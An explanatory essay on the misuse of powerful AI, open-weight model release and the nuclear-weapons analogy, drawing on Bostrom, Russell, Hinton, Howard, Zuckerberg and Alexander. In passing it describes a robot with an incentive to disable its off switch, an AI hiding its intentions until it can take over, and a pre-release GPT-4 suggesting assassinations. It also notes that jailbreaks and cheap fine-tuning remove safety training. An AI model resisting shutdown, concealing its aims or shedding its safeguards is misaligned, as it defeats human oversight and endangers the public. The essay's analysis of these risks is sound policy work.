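# Misuse of Powerful AI: Wide Access to Dangerous Capability and the Search for Designs That Cannot Be Repurposed

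## Why does building a safe AI not prevent its misuse?

Misuse of artificial intelligence (AI) is a person's deliberate use of an AI system to cause harm, for example to run a fraud, break into a computer network or develop a biological weapon. Much research on AI safety deals with a different danger, that a system will act in ways its makers never intended. Preventing that does not prevent misuse. Suppose a careful developer builds a system that helps its users, refuses to assist with serious harm and never acts against the developer's intentions. Someone else could still obtain a copy and retrain it until it no longer refuses, or build a comparable system without the refusals. Either system would be unsafe, even though the careful developer made no technical mistake.

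*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an assessment that drew on more than 100 experts, documents that people already use AI for scams, blackmail and non-consensual intimate images, though systematic data on how common these harms are remain scarce. Several companies released new models in 2025 with extra safeguards (measures to stop a model from helping with harm) because testing had not ruled out that the models could meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The same general-purpose systems serve medicine, research and education, so a measure that keeps them from bad actors (people or groups who want to cause serious harm) may also keep them from everyone else.

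### Misuse and misalignment

A misaligned system pursues aims that its designers or users did not intend. In *Safeguarding the safeguards*, Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh (2023) use intention to distinguish such accidents from misuse. In an accident the system does something nobody wanted, while in misuse it does what its user wanted, often against its developer's wishes. A chatbot that gives a terrorist working instructions is functioning correctly from the terrorist's point of view.

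A more obedient AI system can be more dangerous. In *Misalignment or misuse?*, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) consider artificial general intelligence (AGI), which they define as a hypothetical AI superior to humans in virtually every cognitive capacity. Power and resources help with almost any goal, so an AGI with the wrong goals would have a reason to take them from people. The usual remedy is alignment, which means getting the system to try to do what its designers or users want. But an AGI that fully pursues its operator's goals will pursue malicious goals too. An aspiring dictator's plan to use an AGI, for example, becomes workable only once the system follows orders. Guest and colleagues call this the "bad principal problem", where the principal is whoever the system serves. They add that alignment lowers the bad actor's own risk, since a reliable system is less likely to accidentally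 hurt its user.

Whether a safe AI prevents misuse depends largely on whom it obeys. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, trained its GPT-4 model first to be as helpful as possible and only afterwards to be harmless. Guest and colleagues describe an outside tester who tried the version from between the two rounds while posing as an anti-AI radical who wanted to slow the technology down. The model suggested assassinating leaders of the field, naming them and giving reasons. Nobody has claimed that OpenAI meant to release that version. In one sense it was better aligned than the finished model, because it did whatever a user asked. The finished model instead followed OpenAI, which did not want it to help users commit murder.

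Aligning an AI with a well-meaning developer reduces misuse by users. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung therefore treat the tension between preventing misalignment and preventing misuse as a tradeoff rather than a logical necessity. In principle, some methods could reduce misalignment without adding to misuse, although they judge that many current techniques plausibly do add to it. Alignment protects against misuse by users only as long as the well-meaning developer decides how to train the system.

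### The "Dr. Evil" problem and the second system problem

Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley and co-author of a leading AI textbook, has proposed a design that would keep even very capable machines under human control. In *If We Succeed*, Russell (2022) argues that engineers should stop giving machines fixed objectives and instead build ones that are uncertain about what people want and learn it from human behaviour. In an interview that Martin Ford published as *Stuart J. Russell*, he illustrated the difference with a robot whose only objective is to fetch coffee. It cannot fetch coffee when it is off, so it has a reason to disable its off switch. A robot that is unsure of human preferences has a reason to leave the switch working. If it acts at once, it gets the average value of an action that might turn out good or bad for the person. If it lets the person stop the bad actions,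 those count as zero instead of negative, so the average cannot fall. This assumes the person can tell good actions from bad ones. The robot's incentive to leave the switch working shrinks as it becomes more certain of what people want.

Even if this works, Russell asks how anyone could make sure that people deploy only such systems. He is fairly hopeful that people can agree on standards, because a failure would damage the whole industry and not just the firm responsible, but he is less hopeful about enforcement. The next Dr. Evil, he writes, "might remove the safety catch, so to speak", and release a badly designed system that destroys the world. The interviewer in the Psychology of Technology Institute's *Interview with Stuart Russell* credits him with calling this the "Dr. Evil" problem, after the villain of the Austin Powers films. Russell compares it to malicious software on a vastly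 larger scale, and finds little encouragement in the record of efforts to stop such software.

Russell describes a villain who tries to use AI to rule the world and accidentally destroys it because the AI is misaligned. The villain's motive makes this a case of misuse as well. A solution to misalignment would have prevented the disaster if the villain had adopted it, but nothing in the design would have forced the villain to do so.

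*The second system problem*, a post by the blogger dynomight, describes how a safe AI could be followed by a catastrophe that nobody intended. One person solves the extremely hard problem of building an AI that will never hurt anyone. A second person admires the result, builds another, does the safety work badly, and everyone dies. The first builder has shown that a safe AI can exist, but survival depends on the much stronger condition that nobody ever builds an unsafe one. As an illustration, if each new system carried an independent 1 percent chance of catastrophe, the chance of getting through a hundred systems unharmed would be 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. Real systems are not independent, since their builders copy one another's methods, good and bad.

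The argument depends on two premises. dynomight openly assumes the first, that powerful AI is dangerous unless someone takes care to make it safe. The second is that a single unsafe system can do irreparable damage. If each system can do only limited damage, the second system problem looks more like ordinary computer crime, which is costly and persistent but which societies survive.

Very few people could build a leading AI system from scratch, which Bengio and colleagues estimate would cost hundreds of millions of dollars. More people may be able to alter a system that someone else has paid to develop, depending on how these systems are made and released.

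### How a model gains abilities and then refusals

A modern AI model is a neural network, a large set of simple processing units arranged in layers. Each connection between units has a strength, a number called a weight. During training, an algorithm adjusts the weights to reduce mistakes in the model's outputs. The weights then hold what the model has learned, and anyone with the weights, the accompanying code and a suitable computer can run the model and change it.

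Bengio and colleagues describe AI development as a series of stages. In pre-training, developers feed the model billions or trillions of examples of text, images or audio, for weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This gives the model its broad knowledge. In post-training, developers shape how the model behaves, for example by training a chatbot to answer helpfully and refuse certain requests. Much of this is fine-tuning, which is further training on a smaller set of examples. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, developers reward the outputs that people prefer and penalise the ones they do not. Before release, developers may also add other software around the model, such as a filter that blocks harmful inputs and outputs.

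Before a model is trained to refuse, its weights already hold the knowledge that makes it useful to a biologist or a programmer, including any that is dual-use, meaning useful for harm as well as for good. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026), a proposal for graded access to AI, describes the safety behaviour that fine-tuning adds as shallow and cheap to reverse when the weights are available. A person who has the weights can fine-tune the model to undo this behaviour. Guest and colleagues reported in 2023 that removing most of a language model's safety features this way took only hundreds of dollars and consumer-grade computers.

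### Hosted models and downloaded copies

With hosted access, the weights stay on computers that the developer controls. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (2026) defines a closed model as one where the user submits text, a hidden procedure processes it, and text comes back. For an open-weight model, the developer publishes the complete weights, a description of the model's structure, and enough code to run it on any input. Intermediate arrangements exist, but these two forms give the developer and the user very different powers.

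| | Hosted model | Downloaded copy |
|---|---|---|
| Seeing how people use it | The developer can monitor requests | Nobody has a central view |
| Filters | The developer runs and updates them | The user can switch them off |
| Fine-tuning | Possible only if the developer offers it | Open to anyone with the skill and equipment |
| Ending access | The developer can block a user or shut the model down | The developer has no means of doing so |

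Honest users gain a lot from being able to download a model. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management of Open-Weight Frontier Models* (2026) lists wider access, easier customisation and the ability to adapt and run a model locally among the distinctive properties of open weights, along with the developer's inability to monitor the model or take it back. Scientists can also see the full range of probabilities the model calculates for its next piece of text, which a closed service may hide. AI companies still disagree about how open their models should be. According to *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, Anthropic and OpenAI favour keeping the most advanced models closed, while NVIDIA, Meta and the model-sharing company Hugging Face favour openness.

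A hosted model can still be misused. Users write "jailbreaks", prompts that get past a model's safeguards, and researchers have removed the safety training from a closed model through the developer's own fine-tuning service. Someone who steals the weights can run the model as if they had downloaded it. But a developer who hosts a model can respond to a jailbreak by changing the filters for every user or closing the account of the person who exploited it.

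### Why nobody can recall a released model

Weights are computer files, and a copy works as well as the original. Once people have downloaded them, they can store, alter and share them, and if the developer deletes its own copy, the others are unaffected. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) says open-weight models come with "no undo button". The developer can publish a safer version, but a bad actor has no reason to install it.

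Developers cannot easily find out what happens to the copies either. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) notes that open models often pass through many rounds of modification and redistribution in different countries, and that people have fine-tuned thousands of open-weight text models specifically to disable their safeguards. Alteration is therefore routine, though the number of altered models does not measure the harm that followed, since people may want an unrestricted model for many reasons. *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) describes partial remedies. Developers can embed a "fingerprint" that links an altered model to its source, watch derivatives on public sites, or infer likely misuse from the abuse they see on comparable hosted services. These methods can reveal a problem, but they do not remove the copies.

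A developer who withholds a model loses the benefits of openness for a time but can still release it later, whereas releasing it now requires being right in advance about what people will be able to do with it. Bengio and colleagues report that gains in capability increasingly come from techniques applied after the initial training, so a model that looked harmless in tests before its release may become more capable after others have access to it.

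### Restriction, design and resilience

If a safe design does not by itself prevent misuse, one response is to restrict who has the capability. Guest and colleagues suggest licensing the development of powerful systems, controlling large clusters of computers, securing model weights better and limiting their publication. The public could still use the models through hosted services. Comparisons between AI and nuclear weapons tend to support restriction, but it has a serious drawback, because it concentrates power and relies on the good intentions of the few who hold it. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung warn that a few people with a near-monopoly on obedient AGI could dominate everyone else, and doubt that anyone deserves that much trust.

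Another response is to make the design impossible to repurpose, so that a model stays safe whoever has it. This could mean safeguards that survive fine-tuning, models that never learn the dangerous material, or a design so standard that nobody would think to remove the safety. Russell expressed a hope of this last kind in Ford's interview, where he compared safe AI to bridges. Engineers do not boast of designing bridges that stay up, because staying up is part of what "bridge" means. Success would allow wide access without the danger from altered copies. It would not stop a rich and determined group from building an unsafe system of its own, and such systems may soon reach the public. In November 2025 the second update to the *International AI Safety Report 2025* found that open-weight models were less than a year behind the leading closed ones.

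The remaining response accepts that some bad actors will have capable AI and tries to help society withstand them, such as by using AI to fix software flaws before attackers find them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) holds that prevention alone is not enough once weights are public. A reader who commented on the second system essay went further and argued that restrictions would mostly burden ethical developers while unethical ones evaded them, and that tracking new pathogens and radioactive materials would do more good. dynomight doubts that any reorganisation of society could work against an adversary much smarter than its defenders, and considers as an alternative a first AI that polices all later ones.

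## Is giving everyone powerful AI like giving everyone nuclear weapons?

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has repeatedly compared publishing the weights of large AI models to handing out nuclear weapons. Benzinga's *Let's Open Source Nuclear Weapons Too* takes its title from his side of a November 2023 argument on X with Yann LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, who thought the risks of AI were overhyped. A few months later, Hinton told a conference in Toronto that open-sourcing big models was "like being able to buy nuclear weapons at Radio Shack", an American chain of electronics shops (Balakrishnan and McIntyre, 2024, *AI can't be slowed down, Hinton says in call to ban open-source*).

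Hinton argues that few criminal groups could afford to train a large model, but that a company that publishes its model's weights spares them this expense, because they then need only fine-tune the model (Buntz, 2024, *The Godfather of AI weighs in on engineering controls for superintelligent AI*). In *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024), he expects that designing something like Covid will soon be relatively easy, so that "one crazy person can cause endless chaos", and says that released weights make this easier still.

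Behind the comparison is an argument with four premises:

1. Some AI capability lets a person or small group kill a great many people or do comparable damage.
2. A small share of people would use it for that purpose.
3. If enough people have the capability, at least one of them will belong to that small share.
4. Nobody can reliably stop the attack or undo the damage.

If all four hold, giving everyone the capability eventually leads to catastrophe. Hardly anyone denies that some people want to commit mass murder, and when enough people have the means, at least one is likely to try. People disagree about whether AI provides such a capability, whether defences would hold, and whether keeping AI from most people would be worse.

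### Bostrom's "easy nukes" and Alexander's Model T bomb

In *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), the philosopher Nick Bostrom asks what would have happened if nuclear weapons had been easy to make. A real bomb needs several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which are difficult and expensive to produce. Bostrom imagines that the physicist Leo Szilard, who thought of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933, had found that a piece of glass, a metal object and a battery were enough to make a bomb.

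Szilard would want to keep this secret, but he could not persuade other physicists to stop publishing without telling them why. If the government closed the physics departments, the dismissed students would wonder why, and some would guess correctly. Scientists abroad would make the discovery on their own. After the first cities were destroyed, governments might confiscate glass and batteries, pay informants, raid homes and execute people on the spot for having banned materials. Bostrom calls this the optimistic scenario. In the pessimistic one, societies break up into factions that fight civil wars with nuclear weapons. He writes that we were lucky that nuclear weapons turned out to be hard to make.

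He calls this kind of technology a Type-1 vulnerability. It is so destructive and easy to use that the few people who would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves would very probably devastate it. He calls these people the "apocalyptic residual". By devastation he means the death of at least 15 percent of the world's population, or a drop in global economic output of more than half that lasts over a decade. The definition assumes that the world stays roughly as it is, with police who cannot intercept every small group and no reliable way to govern the world as a whole.

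The easier a weapon is to make, the less destructive it has to be to threaten civilisation. If anyone could make a city-destroying bomb in an afternoon, no single person could end civilisation, but hundreds of people might each destroy a city. Bostrom contrasts this with a bomb that takes five semi-skilled people a year to build and yields only a few kilotons. Most cities would probably survive, and the technology might not count as a Type-1 vulnerability. If those five people could instead spend the year making a pathogen that kills billions from a single release, one success would be enough, and Bostrom expects that civilisation would probably fall within a few years. He notes that the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo and al-Qaeda both sought nuclear and biological weapons.

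The nuclear comparison therefore fits some uses of AI better than others. A model that helped people break into computers might cause many damaging incidents, each of which society could survive. A model that gave small groups the ability to make a highly contagious and lethal pathogen would be much closer to what Bostrom describes. He considers it an open question whether any undiscovered technology would devastate civilisation by default, but he thinks it unreasonable to be confident that none would.

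The blogger Scott Alexander told a similar story in Slate Star Codex's *Should AI Be Open?* (2015), written just after OpenAI was founded with a promise to make its work available to everyone. A group of elites in the 1920s worries that one country will monopolise the atomic bomb. Its physicists invent a bomb that needs no uranium and can be built from the parts of a Model T Ford, but a small mistake in building it would destroy the hemisphere. To prevent a monopoly, the group sends instructions to every household in the world, and disaster follows. Alexander concluded that "AI probably shouldn't be open source any more than nukes should".

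Alexander's main fear, though, was carelessness rather than malice. He imagined a race between Dr. Good, who tests an AI until she is confident that it is safe, and Dr. Amoral, who does not bother. If Dr. Good publishes her research as she goes, Dr. Amoral can download it and switch on the finished system first. Alexander joked that a Dr. Evil with real control over a superintelligent AI would be a reason to celebrate, since most people worried about AI doubted that anyone could control one. His argument is closer to the second system problem than to Hinton's worry about criminals.

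In an email quoted by Willison (2024), OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever argued that if AI improved very suddenly and a safe system was harder to build than an unsafe one, publishing everything would help someone unscrupulous with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe one. He thought it would make sense for OpenAI to become less open as it got closer to building AI, but that sharing everything was still the right strategy in the short term, partly because it helped with recruitment.

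Sam Altman, then OpenAI's co-chair, had given a different answer to the same worry in an interview that Alexander's essay quotes. He said that most people are good and together they contain the bad ones. Similarly, he argued, a great many AIs would stop the occasional bad actor, but nothing could counteract a single AI far more powerful than all the others if it went wrong or a bad actor got control of it.

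### The arithmetic of many holders

Suppose that N people have a dangerous capability and that each has the same independent probability p of causing a catastrophe in a given year. One holder gets through the year without causing one with probability 1 − p, and all of them do with probability (1 − p)^N. The chance of at least one catastrophe is therefore:

1 − (1 − p)^N

Suppose p, the chance that any one holder causes a catastrophe in a given year, is one in ten million. Nobody has measured p, and this value only illustrates how the formula behaves. The yearly chance of a catastrophe rises from 0.01 percent with a thousand holders to 9.5 percent with a million and about 63 percent with ten million, even though each holder is no more dangerous than before.

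Most people who attempt mass murder fail, and defences may stop some of those who would have succeeded. We can account for both by multiplying p, the probability that a holder makes a serious attempt, by the share of attempts that succeed. The table keeps p at one in ten million.

| Number of holders | Every attempt succeeds | 1 in 10 succeeds | 1 in 100 succeeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.01% | 0.001% | 0.0001% |
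| 1 million | 9.5% | 1.0% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | 63% | 9.5% | 1.0% |
| 100 million | over 99.9% | 63% | 9.5% |

The risk depends almost entirely on the product of the three numbers, so a tenfold rise in holders cancels out a tenfold improvement in defence. Going from a thousand holders to ten million would leave the risk unchanged only if the share of attacks that get past defences fell to one ten-thousandth of what it was. That would be a very large improvement, but attackers' incompetence also makes attacks fail, and the two effects multiply. If only one attacker in ten is competent, and defences stop nine out of ten competent attackers, one attempt in a hundred succeeds.

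Risk also accumulates over time, so 1 percent a year becomes about 10 percent over a decade. Fixed defences therefore mostly delay the harm, but defences can improve. Bostrom points out that a period of vulnerability ends once people can afford protection that keeps the damage acceptable.

The formula leaves out several things that could change the answer. For example, it gives every holder the same p, although people differ enormously. Ten million nurses, students and accountants who download a model may add almost nothing to the danger, while one determined terrorist adds a lot. The terrorist also has more reason than most to look for the model, and may be among the first to download it. The number of bad actors with access therefore matters more than the total number of users, and screening users could reduce the risk without making the technology rare. Hosted services allow some screening,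 but none is possible once a model is published as a file.

Attempts are also not independent of one another. Bostrom expects that one nuclear attack in his scenario would give many more people the idea. For a given average number of attacks, such imitation clusters them, so more years pass without an attack but the worst years have more of them. Governments may also tighten their defences after the first attack, but that helps only if the first attack is survivable.

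The p in the formula should also cover only what AI adds. If a chemist could make a poison without AI and would have used it anyway, the deaths do not count against the model. But if AI gives a hundred incompetent people the skills of that chemist, both the success rate and the number of holders rise, so the risk changes along both dimensions of the table.

The probability of at least one event is the right thing to calculate only when a single event would be unacceptable. For smaller harms, the expected number of events is more informative. If all 8.3 billion people on Earth could easily destroy a city and one in ten million did so each year, the world would lose 830 cities a year. This is why Bostrom counts easy-to-make nuclear weapons as a threat to civilisation, even though a single bomb is not. Ransom demands and database thefts are already certain to happen, so it is more useful to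 estimate how much AI increases their number.

### Where AI differs from a bomb

Hinton has described the limits of his own comparison. In One Decision's podcast *The AI Threat No One Knows How to Stop* (2025), a host suggested a disarmament treaty for AI. Hinton replied that AI is mostly very good, with wonderful uses in healthcare and education, whereas nuclear weapons are only good for blowing things up. He said that an attempt to use atom bombs for fracking in Colorado had not worked out well. He argued that nobody will stop AI development because AI has so many good uses. He added that AI is much harder to monitor than nuclear weapons, because inspectors would need access to a country's servers and would then see everything else on them.

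The benefits of AI weaken the case for restricting it, but they don't make an attack less likely. A private citizen has no good use for a nuclear bomb, so even a tiny chance of misuse is reason enough to forbid one. If a model is forbidden, every doctor, teacher and programmer who would have used it well loses that use. Someone who thinks the risk of catastrophe is high has to weigh that loss against the risk, but may still accept it.

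Free copying strengthens the argument for restriction. Bostrom observes that only nine states have nuclear weapons more than seventy years after Hiroshima, and that no terrorist group or other non-state actor is believed to have had one. Treaties helped, but so did the difficulty of producing the fuel, a physical material that governments can guard. Copying model weights requires no such material, and governments cannot recall a published model the way they can dismantle a bomb. An open-weight model is therefore closer to the easily made bomb Bostrom imagines than to a real one, and the relatively good record of nuclear control is less reassuring than it seems.

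But someone with a copy of a model still has more to do before they have a weapon. To release a pathogen, they must obtain materials and work in a laboratory without killing themselves, and these steps give others chances to intervene. Bostrom suggests that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that nobody would need to own a synthesis machine, much as a hosted service lets people use a model without having a copy of it. Computer attacks have fewer physical bottlenecks, because the attacker's materials are software and computing time. Free copying is therefore most worrying where the model can do most of the harmful work itself.

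How much of that work models can do has to be measured. Lawrence Lessig, a Harvard law professor, also makes the nuclear comparison. In 2024 he thought that the models of the time were unlikely to pose a significant risk but that later ones might, according to Transformer's *Lawrence Lessig is very worried about freely available AI model weights*.

The two technologies differ most in what they can do for defenders. Nuclear weapons do not stop other nuclear weapons. States use them to threaten retaliation, which can restrain an enemy government that wants to survive, but the people in Bostrom's "apocalyptic residual" do not much care what happens to them. AI can help defenders find a flaw in a program before an attacker does, and the repaired version can then go to every user. Supporters of open models often add that open-source software became secure because so many people could inspect it.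 Lessig calls this comparison "obviously fallacious", since nobody proposed to protect the world from nuclear annihilation by giving every country the bomb. In the case of software, he overlooks that the same tool helps both attackers and defenders. His argument is stronger for biology, where defenders cannot vaccinate a whole population within a day of learning about a new virus.

### Would restriction concentrate power?

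In *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023), Jeremy Howard argues that trying to keep powerful AI from the public could be more dangerous than letting people have it. Howard, a co-founder of the AI research and teaching group fast.ai, was responding to a proposal that governments set safety standards for developing the most capable models and enforce them, possibly through licences.

He starts from the fact that a general-purpose tool can always be used for harm. Nobody can build a computer or a pen that can't be used for blackmail. A regulator who wants a model that nobody can misuse must therefore deny people direct access to it and allow them only a narrow service based on it. Staff at the company that owns the model keep full access. They can retrain it, study how it works and use it to build the next one, so their lead grows. If most people get their information through such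 a secret model, its owner can shape what they believe.

The greater this advantage becomes, the harder others will try to get it. Howard expects some to steal the weights through bribery, blackmail or deception, and others to seek jobs at the company or the agency that regulates it. Large firms and governments can pay to train their own models. The most powerful technology in the world would then belong to groups with enormous resources and groups willing to steal. He writes, "These groups could become more powerful than any state".

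Howard's claims that restrictions will leak and that they will concentrate power are in some tension. A monopoly can last only if the restrictions keep most people, including most bad actors, from getting the weights. Howard answers that leaks favour the rich and the ruthless. That seems right about a foreign intelligence service, which can spend years stealing a model. It is less convincing about a lone attacker, the kind of person the nuclear argument is mostly about.

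The same arithmetic can also support Howard's argument. A thousand holders gave a yearly risk of only 0.01 percent because each was as harmless as the average person. If instead five organisations controlled the most powerful AI, and each had a 1 percent chance per year of using it to seize lasting control over everyone else, the chance that at least one would do so would be 4.9 percent a year. These numbers are also invented, but they show that fewer holders doesn't necessarily mean less risk. A monopoly gives its holder more to gain from abuse and leaves fewer people able to resist.

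The history of nuclear weapons offers some support for this. Only a handful of states had them, but those states still built up 70,000 warheads. Bostrom cites historians who found that Cold War practices and accidents repeatedly brought the world close to disaster, though they disagree about how much luck was involved in avoiding it. He puts technologies that give a few powerful actors an incentive to cause mass destruction, for example by making it safe to strike first, in a separate category, Type-2a.

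Alexander was more optimistic about the same history in Slate Star Codex, noting that the United States mostly failed to exploit its advantage while it was the only country with the bomb. He also doubted that a company could use AI to dominate everyone, because governments would notice and break it up, as they had threatened to do with Microsoft. If AI improved too quickly for governments to respond, he argued, having given everybody the research would be even more dangerous. This leaves out the possibility of abuse by the government itself. Viktoriya Krakovna (2016), in *Clopen AI*, reported that people working on AI safety disagreed about openness, and she thought many were justifiably afraid of putting AGI and its values in the hands of a few.

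Howard proposes regulating what people do with AI. The law would punish harmful uses, require disclosure when someone connects AI to sensitive infrastructure, and protect places such as chemical laboratories. He reasons that an AI clever enough to exploit a weak point can also show defenders where it is. He grants that fixing it may be a big job, for instance if every benchtop DNA printer turned out to be dangerous, but considers this less intrusive than restricting every computer. His proposal would work best against people who fear punishment and less well against those who expect to die in their own attack, since only the protected laboratories would be an obstacle to them.

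Howard and Bostrom largely agree that full control would require extensive surveillance. Bostrom writes that a general ability to cope with inventions that democratise mass destruction would need "ubiquitous real-time worldwide surveillance". Howard says that strict limits on AI development would require watching every computer, since people can connect home machines over the internet to train a model together. Bostrom thinks such measures could be justified if the alternative were bad enough, while Howard sees them as the end of a free society. The amount of surveillance needed depends on when governments act. While only a few companies can afford to train a leading model, officials can watch a small number of large data centres, but once a model is published, they would have to watch anyone with a suitable computer.

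### The 2026 letter and the balance of power

Twenty-five companies and organisations, including Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and the Linux Foundation, published an open letter called *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* on 24 July 2026. Much of the letter argues that open weights have economic benefits. They let a start-up, hospital or university adapt an advanced model without training one, run it on its own machines, keep control of its data and change suppliers. More firms can compete, which lowers prices and spreads the gains.

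The signatories oppose a ban on open weights, though they accept that open weights carry "real and distinct risks" because developers cannot control what they have released. They argue that if attackers use advanced AI, defenders need models of comparable ability to detect, simulate and respond to attacks. Closed models can also be stolen or misused, or fail in ways outsiders cannot see, and relying on a few of them creates single points of failure. The signatories want protections tied to "real and demonstrated harms" and ask policymakers to avoid premature restrictions.

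Their argument about defenders is a good reason to give defenders access, but it does not show that everyone needs the weights. A company could let trusted security teams use a powerful model through a hosted service. Supporters of openness can reply that nobody could vet all the small organisations with something to protect, and that a hosted model may refuse legitimate security work that resembles an attack. Waiting for demonstrated harm is reasonable when the first harms are likely to be small. It would be a poor policy for a pathogen like the one Bostrom imagines, because the first harm would be catastrophic. The letter discusses attackers only in cybersecurity and does not mention biological weapons.

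The list of signatories to *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* grew quickly. Constantin (2026), in *Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta back open AI. OpenAI didn't*, noted on the first day that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google were missing, and that these leaders in closed models would gain most from a crackdown on open ones. TechRadar reported that OpenAI joined within days. By August the published version carried about 270 names, including OpenAI, Google and Amazon but not Anthropic. Supporters have commercial interests too. Shepard (2026) pointed out that wider use of open models could increase sales of Nvidia's chips.

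In Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an essay published in August 2026, Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, went further than the letter. Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026) reported that Meta would start releasing open models again at the same time. Zuckerberg argues that safety comes from a balance of power. If only one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win in court even when in the wrong, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are today. Likewise, one person with a superintelligent hacker could break into almost anything, but if everyone had one, people would use them to repair their systems and everyone would be safer. He mentions that Hugging Face had recently relied on widely available open models to patch vulnerabilities during a security incident.

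Zuckerberg's examples are less alike than they look. When two equally good lawyers argue before a judge, the one with the weaker case should lose. No judge decides between an attacker and a defender with equal AI, and the attacker may need to find only one flaw that the defender missed. Zuckerberg partly answers this by arguing that equal access to models does not mean equal strength. Police forces and armies will have more computing power, so they can get more out of the same model, and they will sometimes have better models. He also wants AI companies to give governments early access to new models and help them secure critical infrastructure.

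Hinton has a similar hope. He told One Decision that the people with the most resources would have to build powerful, benevolent AIs to keep the malicious ones under control. Both men are counting on defenders being stronger than attackers, but they disagree about whether it is safe for attackers to have the weights of a large model.

David Wroe of the Australian Strategic Policy Institute compares Zuckerberg's position to the claim that only a good guy with a gun can stop a bad guy with a gun. In Open Forum's *Balance of terror*, he recalls that experts spent their careers looking for a stable nuclear strategy between two superpowers, and suggests that finding one for 8.3 billion people would be much harder. Even if widespread AI eventually made everyone safer, the world might first suffer severe attacks. Wroe also rejects the choice between unrestricted access and control by a few, since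 elected governments can regulate AI without monopolising it. This is a fair reply to the starkest versions of the argument about concentrated power, but it does not fully answer Howard, who worries that a licensing agency would itself become a target for the companies it oversees.

Biology is the hardest case for Zuckerberg. He writes that it calls for "additional humility", because there are few precedents for judging how likely an attack is. Bad actors have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and have rarely caused significant problems, perhaps because doing so is less profitable than cybercrime. Wroe reads this as exempting biology from the strategy, and concludes that a strategy that fails for the most dangerous use cannot be trusted for the others. That does not follow, since software may be easier to defend than human bodies. But the problem of biology does mean that a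 balance of power in cybersecurity cannot answer the whole nuclear argument.

### Why Alexander changed his mind

In August 2026, Scott Alexander returned to the subject in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights* and declared himself neutral. He still thought freely available weights would probably be unsustainable in the long run, but he no longer wanted to spend effort on getting them banned.

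One reason is that training advanced AI takes huge amounts of computing power, which he had not expected. Someone who downloads a model today can use it but cannot easily build a better one. When he objected to OpenAI's plans, he and others imagined AI as algorithms that could leak, allowing anyone who had them to become a leading developer. Bill Hibbard (2016), in *A Defense of Humans for Transparency in Artificial Intelligence*, had made a related point in reply to the original essay, arguing that the first human-level AI would need large-scale computing resources.

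This largely answers the fear of Dr. Amoral, who needed to turn published research into a superintelligence. It does little about criminals and terrorists, because they only need to use the model they have downloaded. Alexander has other arguments about them.

He estimates that the best open models have stayed about six months behind the best closed ones for several years, so any dangerous ability should appear first in a closed model, and people will have some months to prepare. He also thinks that most bioterrorists are very bad at what they do. In Wikipedia's list of bioterrorist incidents, the median number of deaths in attacks by non-state groups is zero, and the list omits plotters who were caught before they released anything. Well-known agents such as anthrax and ricin are hard to use on a large scale. AI will make such people twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times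 as effective, so he expects a small attack to alarm governments into acting before a very large one is possible. He expects computer crime to follow the same pattern, with billions of dollars in damage and then a panic in which governments ban open models.

Part of his reasoning is political. The coalition in favour of open weights is strong and sincere, and he thinks that people worried about AI would lose a fight against it and have less influence left to address dangers that give no warning, above all an AI that hides its intentions until it is ready to take over. He also now gives more weight to the benefits of openness. He thinks an AI can really belong to its user only if its weights are open, and he compares the alternative to being a serf on a corporation's land. In 2015 he had dismissed most fears about who would control AI as minor next to the risk of extinction.

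Alexander thinks the best objection to his new position is that bioterrorism is so rare, and AI is improving so fast, that nobody may attempt an attack during the short time when AI makes attackers only slightly more dangerous. The small disaster that was supposed to serve as a warning would then never happen. He replies that AI will probably make attacks more frequent as well as more deadly, and that hacking alone should be enough to get people's attention. But governments would have to respond to a wave of hacking by acting against a biological danger they had not yet seen, before people already had the models needed for an attack on their computers.

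## How dangerous are the models people can already download?

A premise of the nuclear argument is that AI can give one person or a small group the means to kill a great many people or do comparable damage. Tests do not show that any downloadable model does this, but during 2026 such models became much better at attacking computers. The best can write working attack code for known flaws in a web browser, and at least one has taken over a simulated company network without human help. The evidence on biology is more limited and older, and most of it concerns the knowledge models contain rather than what people can do with them.

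### Uplift and marginal risk

Uplift is how much more a person can do with a model than without it. A model that explains how a virus replicates gives no uplift to someone with a biology textbook. OpenAI uses the idea to decide when a model needs stronger protection. Under its policy on dangerous capabilities, the Preparedness Framework, a model has "High" capability in biology if it gives novices meaningful uplift in creating known biological threats.

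Marginal risk is the harm that a new release makes possible beyond what existing tools, including earlier models, already allow. If people can already download a model that helps attackers, a second model of the same ability adds little marginal risk. In *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, Wallace, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) gave this comparison more weight than the company had for earlier releases, because a developer can do little about an open-weight model once it is out. But they warn against relying on marginal risk alone. If every developer checks only that its model is not much better than the last one, a series of small steps can make open models very dangerous without any single release appearing to be the cause.

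The cheapest way to estimate uplift is a knowledge test, in which researchers ask a model questions and compare its score with experts' scores. A high score shows that the model has useful knowledge, but it doesn't show that a novice could act on it.

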